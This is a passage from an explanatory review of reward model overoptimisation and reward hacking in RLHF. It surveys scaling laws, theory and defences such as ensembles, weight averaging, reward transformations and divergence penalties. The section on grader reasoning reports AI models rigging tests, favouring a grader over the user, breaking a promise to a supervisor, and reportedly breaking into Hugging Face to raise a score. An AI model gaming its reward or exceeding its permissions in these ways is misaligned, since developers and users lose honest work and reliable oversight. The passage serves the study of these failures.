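The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same data four times had no effect on it. A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold rewards peaked at almost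 the same divergence.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not a higher gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the reward model harder to fool, so other defences, such as ensembles of reward models, are needed for that.

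The gold model in these experiments belongs to the same family as the proxies, so they may share errors that do not show up in the gold reward. The experiments also leave out the faults in people's choices. If the gold model were trained on labels from people who were swayed by flattery, a policy that learned to flatter it would count as a success. The curves also cover only reward models that output a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against KL divergence for policies and generative reward models of several sizes, but does not fit a law to the results.

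### Rare but enormous errors

How often very large errors occur also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of true quality and an error. In their model, whether a KL penalty can limit the error depends on how heavy the tail of the error's distribution is. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, as it does for many financial losses. A normal distribution has a light tail.

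When reward scores have a heavy tail, a policy can get a very high average score while barely changing. Suppose the reference policy's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes answers that score above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers that score above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. It copies the reference policy the rest of the time, so the average quality of nearly all its answers is unchanged. If scores were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

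Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score at arbitrarily small divergence, with no gain in quality. They do not prove that training finds such policies. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, however, loosening the penalty raises quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

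Existing reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by 0.026 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove a light-tailed error.

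Light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold reward fall, as it did in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. They describe a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. A middling answer that is greatly overrated outscores an excellent one that is scored correctly, so strong selection picks almost only overrated middling answers. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger, which depends on how the errors are spread.

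### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policies it trains still improve and then get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model showed almost no decline when trained with IPO.

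Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't establish which equation best describes the curve.

The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF, where the policy writes new answers and the reward model misjudges them. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two recorded answers have changed relative to each other, so it doesn't directly limit answers outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal case with one prompt and three possible answers. One labeller prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second, and nobody has compared the third with either. The loss is lowest whenever the first two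 answers are equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time meets this condition, but so does one that always writes the third.

Progress is usually measured by how accurately the policy's implied reward predicts held-out choices, but among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries.

### What more preference data can buy

Collecting more comparisons is the obvious remedy, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much it helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p. Somebody compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowing their quality,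 and the policy may then move at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores quality. However the reward model is built, the average gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first half uses the divergence budget, K. Before training, the quality of the policy's answer follows the normal distribution. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²). Training changes only how the policy chooses among answers, so the distribution of their quality can diverge by at most K. Hence Δ²/(2σ²) is at most K, and Δ is at most σ√(2K). This explains why the gold reward in Gao's experiments at first grew roughly in proportion to d.

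The second half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality stays average. No policy can do better than always picking the truly best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, which number at most 2pM on average. The best of k draws from a normal distribution is expected to be at most σ√(2 ln k) above the mean. Setting k to 2pM + 1, where the 1 accounts for the option of giving an average answer, gives the second term.

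Collecting more data has steeply diminishing returns because M is inside a logarithm and a square root. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and the budget K is large enough not to affect the ceiling, 30,000 comparisons give a ceiling of √(2 ln 601), or 3.58. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by 17%, to √(2 ln 6,001), or 4.17.

The formula also suggests a limit on how far to optimise. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), optimising further cannot raise the ceiling and only adds risk. In the example, the limit is 6.4 nats for the smaller dataset and 8.7 for the larger one, or about 1,600 and 16,000 samples in best-of-N. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise the limit as the dataset grows (2.3 nats for each tenfold increase) than for setting it initially.

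Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly near the ceiling. If the comparisons cover every pair within a small set of √(2M) answers, they give the full ranking of that set, and for very large M the gain comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model do not change the form of the result. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the leading term of this guarantee is about 2.0, half the ceiling.

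The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. The reward model in the proof scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, so an answer that nobody has compared with others gets an average score, and optimising harder does no harm. But a trained network extrapolates to such answers and may score them far too high.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data, starting from 600 pairs. They then used each proxy to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward achieved at any value of N. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for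 a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the line in √(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

A straight line in ln M, without the square root, fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, no statistical test could distinguish the two fits, and with noisy labels ln M fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root. The choice makes little practical difference: going from 300,000 comparisons to three million would add 30% of the improvement seen over the whole tested range under the square-root law, and 37% under the linear one.

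The experiment has larger limitations than this. A model replaced the human labellers. The researchers trained no policy and only selected or reweighted answers the reference policy had already written, so they didn't test the proxies on the strange texts that reinforcement learning can produce. They also used the gold reward to find the best N for each proxy, which a developer can't do. The recorded peaks are therefore the best results each dataset could have given with a perfect choice of N.

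### Why almost any proxy can be exploited

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard for how accurate a proxy must be before optimising it can do no harm. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy scores the first higher and the true reward scores the second higher. Training that moves from the second policy to the first would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

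They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomise which rooms it cleans, because a set of rooms the owner prefers never gets a lower proxy reward than one the owner likes less.

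The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

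The condition is demanding for language models because they sample their answers at random. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, so the proxy ranks every pair correctly. A policy that writes the best answer half the time and the worst answer otherwise earns an average of 0.5 on both measures. A policy that always writes the middle answer earns a true reward of 0.6 but a proxy reward of 0.4. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy reward, although its true reward is lower. To rule out such reversals, the proxy must get the relative sizes of all the gaps between answers right, as well as their order.

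The theorem also holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, but not if the set of policies is finite, because useful unhackable proxies then always exist. Skalse and colleagues suggest using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before deploying it.

They also concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if the loss is tiny and training might never make that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. In the formal version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a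 lower true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, a model just past the peak of Gao's curve is overoptimised but does not yet count as reward hacking, because its true reward is still higher than before training.

### Exploiting a reward and reasoning about the grader

So far, the policy has not needed to know that the reward model exists. Gao and colleagues expected this to change. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

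Researchers now use the term reward-seeking for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. The grader may be a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a monitor. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking and gives an example of every combination:

| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the reward |
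|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about the grader | Solves a coding task as asked | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
| Reasons about the grader | Considers rigging the tests but expects to be caught | Rigs the tests after concluding that this will score higher |

The case in which the model predicts that it will be caught is the hardest to detect, because the model behaves well as long as it predicts that a competent grader is watching. It then behaves the same as a model whose goals match its developers' intentions.

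*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt does not work well, because capable models may suspect a test.

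Teaching a model only that the grader likes a certain coding style turned out not to be enough to show whom it follows, because it may adopt the style after inferring that users like it too. Each set of documents therefore describes a grader and a user who want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and the user wants single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the first copy's rate of double quotation marks minus the second's. The gap is large and positive if the model follows the grader, and negative if it follows the user.

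The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the more complex tasks.

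They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

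Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

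*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the study, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed behaviour, so a small gap in another model could mean only that the documents hadn't worked. The graders in the documents score code, and the cheating models had trained against unit tests. No one has yet measured how strongly models come to follow a learned reward model for conversation.

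Reward-seeking would limit what better reward models can achieve. Correcting a reward model that overrates some kind of answer removes the incentive to write such answers, but a reward-seeking policy that predicts the corrected scores does as well as a policy that shares the developers' aims. Training then favours neither policy, and the two may behave differently only where no grader is present or the grader can be fooled. Meinke believes this has already happened, citing an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a high score, although training had presumably never rewarded a break-in.

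## Which training methods make a learned reward harder to exploit?

Developers who know that a reward model overrates a particular trait, such as length, can try to remove that bias directly. But a policy may also exploit errors that nobody has noticed, so researchers have looked for defences that don't require knowing the biases in advance. Some aim to make the score more reliable, for example by combining several reward models or collecting new comparisons. Others leave the errors in place and aim to reduce what the policy can gain from them.

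### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points make somewhat different errors. An ensemble combines the scores of several such models, so an answer gains less when only one member overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ controls how much disagreement lowers the score. If three members give answer A scores of 5, 5 and 1 and answer B scores of 3, 3 and 3, A ranks higher by the mean, but B ranks higher by the minimum, and also by the third method if λ is large enough.

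| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | 3.00 | A |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.89 | 3.00 | B |

The mean is the least cautious rule, because a member that greatly overrates an answer can still cause it to be chosen. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, but a single member that scores a good answer too low can cause it to be rejected. With the variance penalty, the choice in this example switches from A to B once λ exceeds 0.19.

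Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same constant, so each member may settle on a different constant. The minimum could then come from whichever member has the lowest constant for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

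Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models. A reward model with seven billion parameters served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies of 44 million parameters each, differing only in random seed. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules for combining them did not.

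Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four reward models worked about as well as ensembles of five in most cases.

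### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore train a policy to produce quite different answers.

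Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs did best. When the largest reward models were used to select summaries of Reddit posts, the selected summaries beat the reference policy's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did, so the larger model probably shared some of the errors it was meant to detect.

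Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, but in about half of the answers from a policy trained against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. A reward for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because leaving out details reduces the chance of a factual error.

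No combining rule can detect an error that all members make. If every member adds three points for a list, then adding a list raises both the mean and the minimum by three and leaves the variance unchanged. Averaging k members divides the variance of their separate errors by k but does not reduce the error they share. In the earlier case, quality and error both have variance 1, so half of a high-scoring answer's lead is real. If the errors are entirely separate, averaging five reward models raises the real share to 83%. If half of the error variance is shared, five models raise it to only 63%, and no number of models can raise it above 67%.

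*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score converges to the best policy for the members' expected score, which includes any bias they share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members tend to disagree usefully about answers near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. Training moves the policy towards those distant answers.

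### Averaging weights instead of scores

Using an ensemble of five means storing and running five reward models. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead merges the ensemble into one network. It fine-tunes several copies of the same pretrained model with different learning rates, dropout settings and data orders, then averages their weights. Shared pretraining keeps the copies similar enough for the average to be at least as accurate as the individual copies, whereas averaging networks trained from scratch does not work.

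When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the merged model memorised fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the runs learn some feature, the feature has weight p in an ensemble but p² in the merged model, because averaging weakens it in both layers. For example, a feature that one run in five learns has weight 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model.

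The merged model keeps any bias that every run learns, because a feature common to all runs has weight 1 in the merged model, just as it does in an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of reward models that all rely on the length of a summary. Unlike an ensemble, WARM has no disagreement between members to penalise. It also requires shared pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues got their most useful variety from separate pretraining.

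A policy trained against six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. Merging ten delayed the policy's eventual decline but did not raise its peak. The judge was PaLM-L, which had also labelled the training data, so the result is little evidence about biases in those labels. The ensembles compared with WARM had only two members, to save computation, so it is unclear how WARM compares with an ensemble of five or six.

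### Making high scores worth less

Bradley–Terry scores keep rising even after answers are good. Suppose people would prefer one answer to a decent baseline 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Most readers would barely notice the difference between the two answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably, but their scores differ by 2.3 points. At β = 1, training on those scores raises the odds of the second answer against the first by a factor of ten.

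Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

ln σ(r − r_baseline),

where r_baseline is the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula makes σ(r − r_baseline) the predicted chance that a person prefers the answer to the baseline, so the new reward is the logarithm of that chance. Training at β = 1 now raises the odds by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1%. Below the baseline, the reward still rises almost one for one with the score, so the policy gains most by improving its worst answers.

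The choice of baseline matters. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals. Applying the log-sigmoid without a baseline made results worse, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores then determines where the reward levels off.

The logarithm also gives a principled way to combine rewards for several qualities. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and the product is the chance that an answer beats the baseline on every quality, provided that people judge each quality independently for a given answer. The sum therefore works like a logical "and". Here are two answers, with their chances of beating the baseline on each quality:

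| | Helpful | Harmless | Sum of raw scores | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Answer D | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

C and D have equal overall raw scores (measured from the baseline), because D's very high harmlessness offsets its poor helpfulness. With transformed rewards at β = 1, training favours C by a factor of 1.8.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Transformed rewards gave higher win rates than raw ones at every KL divergence they tested. The policies also relied less on lists and on advice to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw rewards encouraged. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the gain at low divergence seemed to come mainly from the "and" effect, with reduced reward hacking adding to it at high divergence.

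With a single reward model, however, the transformation never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. Best-of-N therefore picks the same answer as before, even if the reward model overrates it. Reinforcement learning benefits because the policy now has less incentive to move far from the reference policy for a slightly higher score.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use σ(r − r_baseline) itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). The two formulas treat poor answers very differently, as the gain from raising the score by three points shows:

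| Change in score relative to the baseline | Gain with the log-sigmoid | Gain with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −3 | 2.954 | 0.045 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.500 | 0.635 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

PAR uses the reference policy's own answers as baselines, so most answers start near the baseline, where the reward curve is steepest. The incentive to improve further weakens as the answers get better.

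Fu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They then used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge to measure the final policy's length-corrected win rate against the reference policy on two sets of prompts.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
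| WARM with five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also ended at 0%, possibly because the upper limit rose along with the scores.

The table overstates PAR's benefit because it compares policies at the end of training, long after the raw-score policy had collapsed. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little for the best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy with the highest win rate. Its main benefit is a longer period in which stopping training gives a good policy. The raw-score run also had a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005. In a separate test, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any change to the reward.

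Some of PAR's benefit comes from steadier training rather than protection against bad scores. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. In further tests on HH-RLHF, raw scores caused Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to collapse, but not Qwen3-4B. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so developers who use GRPO can expect a smaller gain than the table suggests.

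Transformations at least give the policy nothing new to exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that when developers add a component to a reward, for example to encourage some desired behaviour, the policy can exploit that component too.

### Charging more for rare answers

The KL penalty limits how far training can move a policy to raise its score, but it only slightly penalizes making a very rare answer somewhat common. *Correlated Proxies* proposes using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio and subtracts 1. If a one-in-a-billion answer becomes a one-in-a-hundred answer, the ratio is ten million, but its logarithm is only about 16.

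This closes the loophole for heavy-tailed scores described earlier, in which rare answers with enormous scores raised the average by at least 10 while barely increasing KL divergence. A policy that gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in every 100 times has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and one that gives an answer scoring above 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 times has a divergence of about 100 million. If the lowest possible score in that example is 1, any policy that raises the average by 10 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 133.

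The proposal builds on the paper's definition of reward hacking, described earlier. That definition starts from a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, with correlation r. For example, in a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and a short calculation shows why.

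Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. Changing the policy can shift the average of that error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

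Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1. The true reward then rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

*Correlated Proxies* also changes the penalty to compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they choose in a given situation. This matters for agents because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different situations many steps later. The new comparison makes no difference for a single reply to a prompt, treated as one action.

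The researchers tested their penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. In all four, comparing situations as well as actions gave a higher true reward than comparing actions alone. Chi-squared divergence often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the penalty's weight. They have to train another network to estimate the divergence.

Developers also rarely know r, because measuring it requires the true reward for a sample of answers. The penalty does not distinguish a rare exploit from a rare excellent answer, so a stronger guarantee against reward hacking may prevent a real improvement.

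### Limiting what the reward model can learn

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, but the answers themselves contain far more. A reward model can use the excess to fit accidental patterns in its training data. *InfoRM* (2024) tries to prevent this with an information bottleneck. An encoder compresses the prompt and answer into a representation, and a second network computes the score from that representation alone. According to *Alignment Tampering* (2026), training maximises the information the representation gives about people's choices while minimising the information it keeps about the answer, with a weight that sets the balance between the two.

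*InfoRM* tested this in simulated RLHF with a larger reward model as the gold reward. With a 1.4-billion-parameter proxy and 25% of labels wrong, raising the KL penalty with a standard reward model at first made training more stable. Training with InfoRM was more stable still and led to a higher gold reward. The bottleneck also improved results more than enlarging the reward model did.

The compressed representation can also help detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each new answer lies from the reference policy's answers in that space, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference answers vary in each direction. Suppose the reference answers have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the two axes are uncorrelated. An answer 0.5 away from the average on both axes is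 0.5 standard deviations away on the first and 5 on the second, so its distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5.02. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay much farther out than normal answers and formed a separate group.

Developers could watch this distance during training and stop when outliers appear, without collecting human judgments at every step. But GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked or not, so the result covers only exploits that GPT-4 can detect. A large distance shows that an answer is unusual, and a very good answer may also be unusual.

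Compression has the same weakness as ensembles when people's choices are themselves biased. If labellers consistently prefer longer or more flattering answers, length and flattery help predict those choices, so the bottleneck will tend to keep them.

### Collecting comparisons where the reward model is guessing

None of these methods gives the reward model human judgments of the policy's new answers. Developers can supply them by collecting comparisons between those answers and retraining the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots. In Eisenstein's experiment, the original data contained little evidence of whether people would like a policy that wrote lists half the time. Comparisons between that policy's answers could have corrected the error that all the ensemble members shared.

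Ramé and colleagues point out that this requires a continuing supply of human labels and computation. Each new reward model can also have new errors for the policy to exploit, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this problem. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training, so they did not test whether ensembles would help as much when developers regularly retrain on fresh data.

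Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but not people's own mistaken preferences. They may even reinforce those mistakes if the policy has become more persuasive. In Wen's experiments, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers after the models' training, and a reward model retrained on such judgments would learn to reward those answers.

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to search for answers that the reward model will misjudge. A language model proposes likely next tokens, and the scores guide the choice among them. Restricting the search to likely tokens should keep the answers fluent, and so closer to what a policy might write than answers from an unrestricted search. Developers then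 add these answers to the training data and retrain the reward model.

Searching for answers that the reward model scores wrongly can target errors more directly than random sampling, but each answer needs a correct label before it can improve the reward model. If the person or model labeling the answer makes the same mistake as the reward model, the search will miss the error or strengthen it.

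## Can one see what a trained reward model rewards?

Most of the defences above work without anyone knowing what a particular reward model favours. Developers who knew could correct the model or choose another before training a policy against it. To find out, they can compare the model's scores on selected answers, examine the network's internal state, or work backwards from a policy already trained against it. An explanation from any of these methods can fit the answers researchers examined and still fail to predict what a policy will learn, because training moves the policy towards answers nobody has examined.

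### Scoring every one-word answer

Nobody can score every possible answer to a prompt, but it is feasible to score every one-token answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten open models that ranked high on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary. There were about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The top-scoring token is the one best-of-N would select if the N samples covered the whole vocabulary, so the method shows exactly which one-token answer unlimited optimisation would produce.

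Two of the ten models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and high scores to "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom" and high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mainly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mainly fragments of computer code. Each model also scored a word for a minority, Black people in one case and gay people in the other, about 2.8 standard deviations below its average token. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety data, but they did not check the data.

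In both models, the best token scored six to seven standard deviations above the average, while the worst scored only about three below. All ten models had this longer upper tail. It suits training, which depends on telling good answers from better ones, but it leaves a narrower range of scores for telling bad answers from dangerous ones.

When the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A policy could exploit an evasive answer that scores well on opposite questions. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this tendency was clear in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". People's choices give no obvious reason to favour common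 words, so the tendency may come from the language model each reward model was built from.

### Values inherited from the base model

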